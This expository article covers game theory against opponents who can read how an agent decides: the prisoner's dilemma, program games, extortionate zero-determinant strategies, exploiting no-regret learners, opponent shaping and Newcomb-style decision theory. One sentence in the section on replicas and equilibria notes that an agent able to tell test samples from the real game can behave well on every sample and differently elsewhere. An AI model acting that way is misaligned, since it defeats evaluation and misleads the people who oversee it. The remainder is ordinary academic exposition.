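# Behaviour and nature in games: playing against opponents who can read how an agent decides

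## Moves, policies and decision procedures: what an opponent can know about a player

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one agent's choice depends on what other agents choose. In most of its models, a player can respond to an opponent's moves or to a guess about them. Some opponents can also learn how a player decides. One piece of software can examine another before dealing with it, and Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, point out that a company can read another company's bylaws. Such an opponent can respond to how the player decides, and so to what the player would do in situations that have not come up yet.

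### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. The standard payoffs are these, with the player's own payoff before the opponent's:

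| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the opponent cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the opponent defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better either way, which means that it strictly dominates cooperation. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains as a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing her own strategy alone. Both players get 1 in this equilibrium, though each would get 3 if they both cooperated.

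Repetition changes the calculation, because a player can answer a defection in a later round. It does not help if both players know which round is the last. They will defect in that round whatever happened before, which removes any reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the argument runs back to the start. If the end is uncertain and another round is likely enough, cooperation can hold. The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that made Robert Axelrod's work famous in the early 1980s, the second in a field of sixty-three. (In a rerun about twenty years later, under much the same rules, it came fourteenth out of fifty.)

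### What a record leaves out

Tit for tat responds only to behaviour, meaning the moves an agent has made and others have observed. An agent's policy is the full rule that assigns a move to each situation, including situations that have never arisen. Game theorists use "strategy" in a similar sense, since a pure strategy specifies a choice for every point at which the player has to choose. A single prisoner's dilemma between strangers has only one such point, so the policy is just a move. If the game repeats, or a player can react to who the opponent is, the policy applies to many situations, and the observed moves cover only some of them.

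Suppose two agents belong to a population where everybody cooperates. One cooperates with anyone, while the other cooperates only with cooperators. After a thousand games, each has made a thousand cooperative moves and earned 3,000 points, and no statistic computed from their records could distinguish them. Their policies differ in how they respond to defectors, but neither has met one yet. Against a defector, the unconditional cooperator gets 0 points and the defector gets 5. The conditional cooperator also defects if it recognises the defector, and both get 1.

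In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) simulated populations made up of eight kinds of program that could read one another's code, and let the higher-scoring ones multiply. Every population ended in full cooperation, most of them as a mixture of three programs: one that always cooperates, one named after tit for tat, and one that cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate. These three earn the same with one another whatever their shares of the population, so the payoffs don't favour any of them. But they differ in how well they resist newcomers. Three of the other programs can invade a population of unconditional cooperators, and one can invade the tit-for-tat population. Against the program that demands a proof, none of the eight earns more than that program earns against itself. The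 eight were a small, hand-picked set, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for any strategy in the repeated game, there is a different one that plays identically both against the original and against copies of itself.

In a repeated game, an opponent who cannot read how a player decides can still learn more than the record of past moves shows by defecting once and watching the response. Against tit for tat, the prober loses one point by doing this, getting 5 for the defection and 0 on returning to cooperation, where two rounds of mutual cooperation would have brought 6. The loss can be far larger against GRIM, which cooperates until its opponent's first defection and then defects forever, so the prober never again gets more than 1 point a round. Li, who won the tournament rerun, faced this trade-off. Li's program could have identified any strategy on a list of familiar ones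 within three rounds by opening with a defection, but it would have lost all cooperation with GRIM. Li instead had it play tit for tat for six rounds, which sacrifices less but cannot distinguish between strategies that never defect first. A one-shot game leaves no room for such experiments. A reader, meaning an opponent with some access to how an agent decides, can find out what the agent would do to a defector without having to defect.

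### Same policy, different code

Two agents can also share a policy but differ in their decision procedure, the computation that produces the policy. The two programs below play the one-shot game, and each receives the text of its opponent's program before it moves. The first is essentially the "CooperateBot" of Critch and colleagues.

```
def plain(opponent):
    return C

def roundabout(opponent):
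    n = len(opponent)
    if (n + n) % 2 == 0:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The second program doubles the number of characters in the opponent's code and cooperates if the result is even. Doubling a whole number always gives an even number, so the line that returns a defection never runs, and both programs cooperate with everyone. Judged by their moves, they are the same agent, but a reader who compares their code will treat them as different, and a careless reader may see the defection line and expect the second program to defect. This matters when a player's cooperation depends on the opponent's code. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a program called CliqueBot that cooperates only with exact copies of its own code, and so does not cooperate with an agent that is "functionally identical yet formatted differently". Duclaux and colleagues measure the similarity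 of two programs in both ways. They count the opponents against which the programs' moves differ, which is a distance between policies, and the edits needed to turn one program's structure into the other's.

Whether two descriptions define the same policy depends on which situations can occur. In Bruce Linster's simulations of the repeated game, each strategy was a small machine with an opening move and an instruction for each of the four possible results of the previous round. There are thirty-two such descriptions but only twenty-six distinct strategies. Four of the descriptions, for example, produce unconditional cooperation, because a machine that starts by cooperating and always cooperates after its own cooperation never uses its instructions for what to do after defecting. If the machine occasionally defects by accident, however, it does use those instructions, and the four descriptions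 define four different policies.

An agent's nature is its policy together with its decision procedure, as distinct from its observed moves. A strategy is behaviour-based if it responds only to the opponent's moves, and nature-based if it responds to the opponent's policy or procedure. These labels are descriptive, and the literature uses several other terms. Philosophers write about dispositions, which are settled tendencies to act on a certain policy, and David Gauthier used "transparency" to mean that others can see a player's intentions completely. Economists and computer scientists call players translucent if a change in their strategy may leak out before the moves are final. A game between programs that receive each other's code is called a "program game" or an "open-source game", terms that *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) treats as synonyms.

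### Ways of reading an opponent

Readers differ a good deal in what they can get at.

- Inspecting the code gives the reader the decision procedure itself. Working out the policy from it is another matter. In a 2013 tournament each program received its opponent's source code, and *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts that analysis of the code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. A successor tournament offered a safe way to simulate the opponent instead.
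- Simulation, which means running the opponent's program on a chosen input, reveals its move in that one situation. The reader does not have to understand the code, and learns nothing certain about inputs it has not tried. Two programs that each begin by simulating the other will never finish; the remedy that Levine describes is to act without simulating some small fraction of the time.
- A proof reveals a property of the policy, such as "this program cooperates with me", and can cover endlessly many situations at once. If the proof system is sound, the conclusion is certain. A failed search is much weaker evidence. Critch and colleagues give the example of a program that considers only proofs of up to ten characters: it cannot establish even that a program consisting of one instruction to defect will defect, because the proof is longer than that.
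- Statistical prediction reveals how probable each move is, and perhaps nothing about why. The philosophers' standard case is the reliable predictor in Newcomb's problem, who puts money in a box or leaves it empty according to the choice he expects. A prediction that draws only on an agent's own record cannot separate the two cooperators with identical histories.
- Outward signs reveal a present intention, with a margin of error. Between people these include tone of voice and facial expression. Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, suggest that a player's guilt about defecting may be visible to the other player, and mention enlarged pupils as a cue that often goes with deception.
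- Similarity to oneself reveals that the opponent will probably do whatever the player does. An exact replica is the extreme case. At the weak end, Duclaux and colleagues mention agents that know little more than that they belong to the same family of AI models. This kind of reading slides easily into projection. In experiments by Orbell and Dawes, people who expected cooperation seem to have relied on their own tendency to cooperate, and not on any insight into the other person's character.

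### Why a reader upsets the usual argument

The argument for defection compares payoffs of 5 and 3, then 1 and 0, each time holding the opponent's move fixed while the player's own move changes. This is legitimate when one player's change of strategy leaves everyone else's strategy unchanged, and Halpern and Pass call such players opaque. Strangers making sealed, simultaneous choices fit this description well. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, had already noted an exception. The rules require each player to choose without knowing the other's choice, but it is conceivable that one player "finds out" anyway.

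Suppose the opponent can read how the player decides, and cooperates exactly when the player will cooperate. If the player switches from cooperation to defection, the opponent now defects too. The payoff table has not changed, but the player can no longer get 5 or 0. The remaining results are 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, so the player does better by cooperating.

Nash's test also works for programs. In a program equilibrium, no player gains by submitting a different program while the other players' programs stay the same. An opponent's move may still change, because the opponent's program receives a different input. Letting programs read each other can add cooperative equilibria, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium because a program that ignores its input and always defects is a best reply to another of the same kind.

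When each player's policy depends on the other's move, the game may have no outcome. If one player's policy is "do the same as the other" and the other player's is "do the opposite", no pair of moves satisfies both. Two programs that each try to work out the opponent's move and do the opposite are likely to loop forever. Using a payoff table presupposes that every pair of strategies produces an outcome, and people who design agents to read one another have to ensure that this is true.

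Replicas raise a harder question. When an opponent reads a player's program before moving, the choice of program is a cause of the opponent's move. A replica deciding in another room does not react to the player, though its move will match hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people remain divided over whether she should count that match as a result of her own choice.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a condition under which access to an opponent's nature does not weaken the argument for defection. Suppose each player could replace any program she might submit with another that looks the same to the opponent and makes any move she likes. Then the outcomes of equilibria in which neither player randomises are exactly those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. For example, learning which language an opponent's program is written in does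 not help if both cooperators and defectors can write in it. Testing an agent on a set of sample situations does not help either if the agent can tell them from the real game, because it can behave well on every sample and differently everywhere else.

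## How an opponent who knows the rule exploits a player who responds only to moves

An opponent who knows a player's behaviour-based strategy has a good deal of control over that player. The argument for this has three premises.

1. The player's moves are a function of the opponent's earlier moves, perhaps with some chance mixed in.
2. The opponent knows the function.
3. The opponent chooses her own moves freely, and the player keeps to the same function whoever he meets.

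An opponent who knows the rule a player uses to respond to her moves can work out what any sequence of moves would earn her, at least on average, and play the one that earns the most. The game becomes a planning problem for her because the player's rule is fixed.

Steering a player does not always harm him. If he always defects, an opponent who knows his rule does best by defecting too, and both earn 1 a round. If he plays GRIM, which defects forever once the other player has defected, and the game is likely enough to continue, she does best by always cooperating, and both earn 3 a round. Her knowledge even helps him here, because she doesn't need to test his rule by defecting. Steering harms him when her best plan includes defecting while he cooperates.

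An agent is unexploitable if it never cooperates while its opponent defects, and unconditional defection is the only behaviour-based strategy that meets this standard. Both players move at the same time, so the player must choose before he sees the opponent's move in that round. If he would cooperate after some series of moves that the opponent can bring about, she can bring it about and then defect. Whether she gains overall depends on what his rule does afterwards.

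### A single round, and ten rounds of tit for tat

A one-shot game has no earlier moves, so a player who responds only to moves has to treat every opponent the same way. If he always cooperates, an opponent who can read his rule will defect and get 5 points to his 0. The same opponent would cooperate with a player who can read her too and cooperates only if she will, and each would get 3 points. She would treat the two players differently even if their records were identical.

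The unconditional cooperator does no better if the game repeats. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) gives constant defection as a best response to him, but also lists less obvious ones. One is a rule that cooperates half the time after mutual cooperation and never otherwise. It may cooperate at first, but it never does so again after its first defection.

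Tit for tat is much harder to exploit, since it answers every defection in the next round. It has no next round after the last one, however. Suppose that a reader plays it for exactly ten rounds and knows this. These are some of her options:

| Reader's plan | Reader's score | Tit for tat's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 30 | 30 |
| Defect only in round 10 | 32 | 27 |
| Defect in rounds 9 and 10 | 30 | 25 |
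| Alternate, starting with a defection | 25 | 25 |
| Defect throughout | 14 | 9 |

Defecting only in the last round is the best of all her plans, including those not in the table. Defecting in any earlier round gains her at most 2 points in that round, 5 instead of 3, but makes tit for tat defect in the next round instead of cooperating. She then loses 4 points if she defects and 3 if she cooperates. In round 10 she gains the 2 points and loses nothing afterwards.

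The obvious fix, in which the player copies his opponent for nine rounds and defects in the tenth whatever happens, fails because she can read the new rule too. Her move in round 9 no longer affects what he does in round 10, so she defects in both rounds and wins by 30 to 25. The player scores 2 points fewer than he did before the fix. Repeating it loses him another 2 points each time and ends with both players defecting throughout for 10 points each, as in the usual argument about a known last round.

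### How a player can enforce an unequal share

Three points in ten rounds is a modest loss, but Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a way to steer a responsive opponent that gains far more points over a long game, even when nobody knows which round is the last. The result, by a computer scientist and a physicist, surprised specialists who had studied the game for decades.

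A memory-one strategy depends only on the result of the previous round. There are four possible results, so four probabilities of cooperating describe it completely, apart from an opening move that hardly matters in a long game. The first probability applies after both players cooperated, the second after only she did, the third after only he did, and the fourth after both defected. Tit for tat is (1, 0, 1, 0). Press and Dyson's example, (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), looks like a slightly stingy, slightly erratic version of tit for tat.

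Each player's surplus is their payoff minus the 1 point they would get from mutual defection. For each result, the table gives her surplus minus three times his. The last column gives the change in her cooperation, which is her chance of cooperating in the next round minus her move in this one (1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting).

| Previous round | Her surplus | His surplus | Hers minus three times his | Her chance of cooperating next | Change in her cooperation |
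|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 | −4/26 |
| Only she cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 | −13/26 |
| Only he cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row the change in her cooperation is exactly one twenty-sixth of the surplus figure. Over a long game these changes must average out to zero, because her rate of cooperation has to stay between 0 and 1 and so cannot keep rising or falling. The surplus figures therefore average out to zero too, which means her average surplus is three times his. This holds whatever he does, since the reasoning assumes nothing about his strategy.

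The same reasoning covers a whole family of strategies. If the four changes equal α times her payoffs plus β times his payoffs plus a constant γ, then the long-run average scores satisfy

α·(her score) + β·(his score) + γ = 0.

Press and Dyson derived this from a matrix whose determinant is zero under the same condition, so they named the family zero-determinant strategies. The extortionate strategies in the family enforce (her score − 1) = χ × (his score − 1), where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. Tit for tat also belongs to the family, with χ equal to 1.

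His best reply to the strategy with factor 3 is to always cooperate, though this brings him far less than the 3 points of mutual cooperation. If he always cooperates, each round ends either in mutual cooperation or with her defecting on him. After mutual cooperation she defects with probability 4/26, and after defecting she cooperates again with probability 7/26. In the long run these switches balance, so on average seven of every eleven rounds are mutual cooperation and she defects in the other four. Her average score is (7×3 + 4×5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and his is (7×3 + 4×0)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. If he always defects, she soon stops cooperating for good and both average 1.

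She can set the factor χ as high as she likes, but a higher factor weakens his reason to cooperate. As χ grows, her best possible score approaches 13/3 while his approaches 1, which he could get by always defecting. A longer memory does not help him against a single opponent of this kind, because Press and Dyson prove that for any long-memory strategy he might use, there is a short-memory one that leads to the same scores.

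Other strategies in the family let her fix his score at any value between 1 and 3, whatever he does, though she can't fix her own. Press discovered them by accident. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, he recounts that his search program kept crashing at certain strategies because he had written it assuming that a player's strategy always affects her own score.

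### An opponent who climbs, and one who can refuse

The extortioner can exploit her opponent without knowing his rule in detail, as long as he adjusts his play towards whatever raises his own score. Press and Dyson call such an opponent an "evolutionary" player. He may be very good at searching for better strategies, but he does not consider her score or whether she might change her strategy. With an extortion factor of 3, she gains three tenths of a point for every tenth he gains.

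Press and Dyson simulated an opponent who improved his strategy in small steps against an extortioner with factor 5. They ran the simulation ten times, varying which of his four probabilities he could change most easily. In every run, he ended at the highest score available to him, 1.59, and the extortioner ended at 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens, though many more unpublished runs had the same result. They write that she doesn't need to adjust her strategy against such an opponent.

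A player with a theory of mind, in their sense, credits her with a strategy that she might alter in response to what he does. That gives him a reason to defect even though it lowers his own score, because he can hope to bring her factor down. The repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept the division or reject it and leave both with nothing. Defecting can work only if she is paying attention. If she isn't, it only loses him points, and a player who could read her code and see that it never changes would do best to cooperate and take his 1.91.

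In the Edge discussion, Press describes a friendlier use of the same mathematics. Two players who understand these strategies could each set the other's score at 3. Neither could gain by cheating, because neither controls their own score. Each could also lower the other's score for a while as a penalty.

### What people do when a program extorts them

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested this with sixty first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played sixty rounds against a computer program, without knowing the length of the game or that the opponent was a program. Two of the four programs were extortionate, and the harsher one had a factor of 3, as in the worked example. The other two were generous. A generous strategy also enforces a linear relation between the scores, but around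 the mutual-cooperation payoff, so its user bears most of the loss when cooperation is incomplete. To earn the most money against any of the four programs, a student should have cooperated in every round.

Both extortionate programs outscored their human partners, as the theory requires, but earned less than the generous programs. The harsher extortioner averaged 19.2 cents a round, while the more generous of the generous programs averaged 23.7 cents. Across all four programs, the generous ones earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortion and 67.7% against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner did not cooperate at all, compared with one in thirty of those facing a generous program.

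A student who cooperated 10% less with the harsher extortioner lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues compare this ratio to those in experiments where people could pay to punish each other. Students did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were equally complicated and gave similar incentives. This suggests that the students who resisted extortion hadn't simply failed to work out that cooperation would earn them more.

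The students may have been trying to discipline an opponent that was in fact a fixed program. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) had 256 students play either 60 or 500 rounds and told half of them that the opponent was a computer. The opponents were the harsher extortioner and the more generous of the generous programs from the earlier experiment. When students had not been told, the generous program scored higher in both the short and the long games. When they had been told, the two programs scored about the same over 60 rounds, but the extortioner won over 500, by 2.943 points a round to 2.263. In the last 60 of those rounds it averaged 3.127, more than a player gets from mutual cooperation.

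In that condition the students cooperated at nearly the same rate with both programs, 68% with the extortioner and 65% with the generous one. The gap in scores therefore comes mostly from how the two rules divide the losses when cooperation is incomplete. The comparison also suggests that people gave up on punishment once they knew they faced a machine, so learning this fact about the opponent's nature made them easier to exploit.

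Between people, extortion seems to need some outside support. In Becks and Milinski (2019), *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, pairs of students played 49 rounds against each other. Without a bonus, they played generously and showed no sign of extortion. In other games, a player could win 10 euros by earning at least 10% more than the partner, and the players who won it tended to behave like extortioners. Their partners often defected in protest, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. Without the 10 euros, they would have earned less than the generous players.

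Power over a partner can have the same effect as a bonus. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, thirteen of the twenty-nine players who held an advantage over their partners behaved extortionately. These thirteen earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for the other sixteen, and the extortionate players' partners earned 16.1. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the attempt made cooperation break down.

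### Extortioners among other strategies

An extortioner's results also depend on how many others play the same way. If two players with factor 3 meet, each strategy forces its user's surplus over 1 to be three times the other's. Both surpluses must then be zero, so both players average 1. The mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak made this point in a discussion with Press and Dyson on Edge, and also objected to the word "evolutionary". Evolution takes place in populations, they wrote, and an individual who improves his play is only adapting. As a successful strategy spreads through a population, its users meet one another more often.

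In the worked example, extortioners with factor 3 in a large population average 1 point a round each. An unconditional cooperator who joins them averages 1.91, even though every partner outscores him, so cooperators spread. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) analysed this in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* for strategies that enforce a linear relation between scores. Extortion is unstable in large populations but can last in small ones. It spreads in a population of two because a strategy only has to outscore its one partner.

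Extortion plays a useful role in the same model. Extortioners do as well as unconditional defectors in a population of defectors, so they can spread there by chance, and they then reward newcomers who cooperate. When the modellers removed all strategies close to extortion from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size. Large populations ended up with mostly generous strategies, but not permanently, because unconditional cooperators could drift in among them and selfish strategies could then exploit the cooperators.

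Extortioners might avoid trouble with each other by recognising one another, cooperating among themselves and extorting everyone else. Adami and Hintze (2012) considered such players in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*. They expected any advantage to be short-lived, because opponents would evolve ways to defeat the recognition.

An opponent can recognise an extortionate strategy to some extent from moves alone. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, estimate a player's four cooperation probabilities from a record of play, find the extortionate strategy that fits them best, and measure how far off the fit is. A short record can be misleading. In one match of twenty rounds, an extortionate strategy whose true probabilities were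 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0 cooperated at rates of 1, 1/5, 3/8 and 0, which do not match any extortionate strategy exactly. And a partner who always cooperates never sees how the other player responds to a defection, so two of the four probabilities cannot be estimated from the record.

They then applied the method to a tournament of 204 strategies. Three programs built for extortion outscored their partner in about 86% of their matches but finished 200th to 202nd, with about 1.8 points a round, because they spent about two thirds of their rounds in mutual defection. The top strategy averaged 2.944 and outscored its partner in only 23% of its matches. Tit for tat never outscored anyone and came 69th. The leading programs, trained to maximise their score, cooperated with strong opponents and behaved extortionately towards some weak ones.

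A fixed extortioner uses one rule against everybody, while a player who can read her opponents' rules can fit her play to each of them. Glynatsi and Knight calculated the best memory-one response to 1,000 random pairs of fully known opponents, and in many cases it was not extortionate. They also found that a longer memory helps against more than one opponent. In 152 trials, a strategy that also remembered the opponent's first two moves never did worse than the best memory-one response and often did better. Press and Dyson's proof that a longer memory brings no advantage applies to play against a single opponent.

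### Opponents who know how a player learns

The third premise still applies to a player who learns, if he follows a fixed learning algorithm. He changes his rule as he goes along, but his moves are still a function of what has happened so far, so an opponent who knows the algorithm can plan around it. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) describes this as an important danger of using learning algorithms in repeated games.

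Much of the research concerns no-regret algorithms. A learner's regret is the difference between what he earned and what he would have earned by playing the single best action in every round, with the opponent's moves unchanged. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. Many popular no-regret algorithms are also "mean-based", meaning they nearly always choose the action that would have earned the most so far.

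Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask how much an opponent, the "optimizer", can earn from such a learner. They compare her earnings with the Stackelberg value, which is what she could get in a single round by announcing her strategy (possibly a random mixture of actions) and letting the learner choose his best reply. Under mild conditions, she can get arbitrarily close to that value against any no-regret learner by playing a strategy close to the one she would announce in every round. Against a mean-based learner, she can sometimes get much more.

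In their example game, the optimizer chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. The optimizer's payoff is listed first. The learner's payoff for Top and Left is a small positive number, here 0.02.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

She does well only when she plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If she announces that she will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and she loses 2. If she plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives her more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

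Now let her play 1,000 rounds against a learner who always picks the column with the highest total so far, counting what each column would have earned him. She plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. His totals develop like this:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | −500 | 0 |
| 510 | 0 | −490 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −490 | 0 | 0 |

In the first half he plays Left, and she earns about 0. When she switches to Bottom, Left loses its small lead within about ten rounds. Middle is now the best reply by one point a round, but it ended the first half 500 points behind and only catches up at the very end. He therefore plays Right for about 490 rounds, and she earns 2 in each. Her total is about 980, or nearly 1 a round, in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0.

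The learner met his own standard, since he earned about 0 in total and playing any single column throughout would have earned him no more. But he would have earned about 490 points more by playing Middle each time he played Right. A stricter standard, no swap regret, rules out gains from replacing one action with another wherever he used it. Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer can't average more than the Stackelberg value against a learner who meets this standard, apart from an amount that becomes negligible over a long game. The same limit holds in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, and in games where the learner has only two actions.

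The prisoner's dilemma has two actions, so this trick does not work there. But a no-regret learner can cooperate in only a vanishing share of rounds, because each time he cooperates he gets at least 1 point less than he would have got by defecting against the same move. He is safe, but he and his opponent both end up with about 1 point a round. Measuring regret with the opponent's moves held fixed ignores how she might have responded to his cooperation.

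To plan against a mean-based learner, the optimizer can treat his running totals as the state of a system that her moves change. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* left open how to compute her best plan, and *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) examined whether any fast algorithm can find it. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes that a profitable plan may deliberately pass through states she would never reach by repeating one strategy, as happens when she spends 500 rounds on Top. It also cites a 2018 result by Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg that a seller can take almost all the value of trade from a buyer who bids with a mean-based algorithm.

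Facing more than one learner can weaken the optimizer's position. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two no-regret learners in which she earns strictly less than the Stackelberg value. That value is defined by assuming that the learners respond to her announced strategy with a Nash equilibrium between themselves, which no-regret learners need not do. If the definition allows the learners' actions to be correlated, she can again guarantee herself the Stackelberg value.

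In machine learning, opponent shaping refers to methods in which an agent takes account of how its own play changes what another agent learns. An ordinary reinforcement learner adjusts its policy to raise its own expected payoff and treats the other agent's policy as fixed. Two such learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method called LOLA, for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. A LOLA agent calculates the small step that the other agent's learning rule is about to take, and adjusts its own policy to raise the payoff it expects after that step. The agent can therefore benefit from giving up some payoff now if this teaches the other agent that cooperating raises its own payoff.

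Press and Dyson's extortioner similarly shapes a player who adjusts his strategy to raise his own payoff. She does this without any calculation during the game, and he learns to submit. Shaping can also produce reciprocity. When both agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma train this way, they can learn to play something close to tit for tat. The original LOLA needs the parameters of the other agent's policy. A later method, Advantage Alignment, uses an estimate of how good each move is for the other agent, so it requires observing the other's payoffs but not access to its parameters.

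## Whether it is rational to act on a disposition that others reward

A player whose opponent is good at reading him gains from being someone who cooperates with cooperators. But her move depends on what she has learned about him, not on what he then does, so once she is going to cooperate, he would gain 2 points by defecting. If she has read him correctly, he cooperates anyway. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether he is then acting rationally or merely has a beneficial disposition to act irrationally.

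### Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent may take either two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that he would take only that box, and she has already left.

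Agents who take only box B average $990,000. Agents who take both average $11,000, since they get $1,000 in 99% of cases and $1,001,000 in the rest. Taking only box B pays more on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. But whatever box B contains, an agent who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more than if he had taken only box B. This is the usual argument for defection, with the contents of the box in place of the opponent's move. David Lewis showed in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma against one's psychological twin has the same structure.

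The two main theories of rational choice disagree about this problem. In evidential decision theory, an agent picks the act he would be most pleased to learn he had picked, so he takes one box. In causal decision theory, he picks the act with the best effects, and because he can no longer affect what is in box B, he takes both.

The theories agree again if box B is transparent too. The predictor now fills it if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent who can see the million learns nothing more about it from his own choice, so both theories tell him to take the extra $1,000. Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a similar case in 1978, which Yudkowsky (2010) discusses in *Timeless Decision Theory*. In their imaginary experiment, 10,000 of a million participants found a million dollars, and 9,900 of those 10,000 left a visible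 thousand dollars behind. Gibbard and Harper thought it absurd to call the 9,900 rational, even though they make up nearly all the millionaires.

People tend to judge Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem the other way. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and offers to take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She can't enforce the payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. A man who knows that he won't pay once he is safe cannot honestly promise to, so she leaves him there. Paying after the rescue costs him $1,000 and gains him nothing, just as leaving box A behind does. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if his life is worth $1,000,000 to him, this is the transparent-box problem in another setting. They suspect that people judge the two differently because the money left behind is so vivid in the box problem, and because refusing to pay the driver betrays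 a rescuer.

In Yudkowsky's version of the desert case, the driver is entirely selfish and isn't trying to reward irrationality. The trip costs her $20 in food and petrol, so she wants to pick up people who will pay her $100 and leave the others. If she went by the man's record, a causal decision theorist could pay her in order to get lifts in future. The difficulty arises because she reads his intention directly. Repeating Newcomb's problem five times doesn't remove the difficulty, because a predictor who can follow a causal agent's reasoning knows that the agent will take both boxes in the last round. The same argument then applies to each earlier round, back to the first, as it does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

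### Fair and unfair problems

Critics taunt causal decision theorists with the question "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" Gibbard and Harper replied that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. James Joyce has a character called Rachel, who takes the $1,000, make this reply. She admits that she would like to be her friend Irene, who refuses the $1,000 and is rich. But she envies Irene's options rather than her choice, because the million was never available to Rachel and $1,000 was the most she could have got.

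A judge could reward a bad way of deciding, for example by paying a million dollars only to agents who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, after checking that this was their reason. An agent who picks the same option by weighing the consequences gets nothing, because the judge responds to the agent's decision procedure. Newcomb's predictor responds instead to the agent's policy. If the options are labelled "one box" and "two boxes", an alphabetical chooser will take one box and find the million there, but so will everyone else who predictably takes one box, for whatever reason.

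A problem is fair if its payoffs depend on what an agent does or would do, and not on how he reaches his choice. Yudkowsky's more exact term is "decision-determined", which means that the payoffs may depend on the choices an agent makes, or would make, in decisions he really faces in the problem, but on no other property of the agent.

A problem can be unfair even if everyone who made the same choice has had the same result. Suppose everyone who took a vaccine was ill for a month, but only because they all happened to have the same genotype, and people with another genotype would have been ill for a day. The record would look fair, though the outcome depends on genes. Nozick's original problem is also unfair, because his predictor left box B empty for anyone she expected to decide by tossing a coin. A game against CliqueBot is unfair too, because the result depends on the exact code of CliqueBot's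 opponent.

Yudkowsky and Soares use this distinction to defend Newcomb's problem. An agent may not control which decision procedure he has, but he does control what he chooses, and the predictor responds only to that choice. In their words, she "doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers." The decision theorist Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that this sense of fairness suits their own theory. A causal decision theorist will call the problem unfair on the grounds that the outcome depends partly on what is already in the box, which the agent doesn't control.

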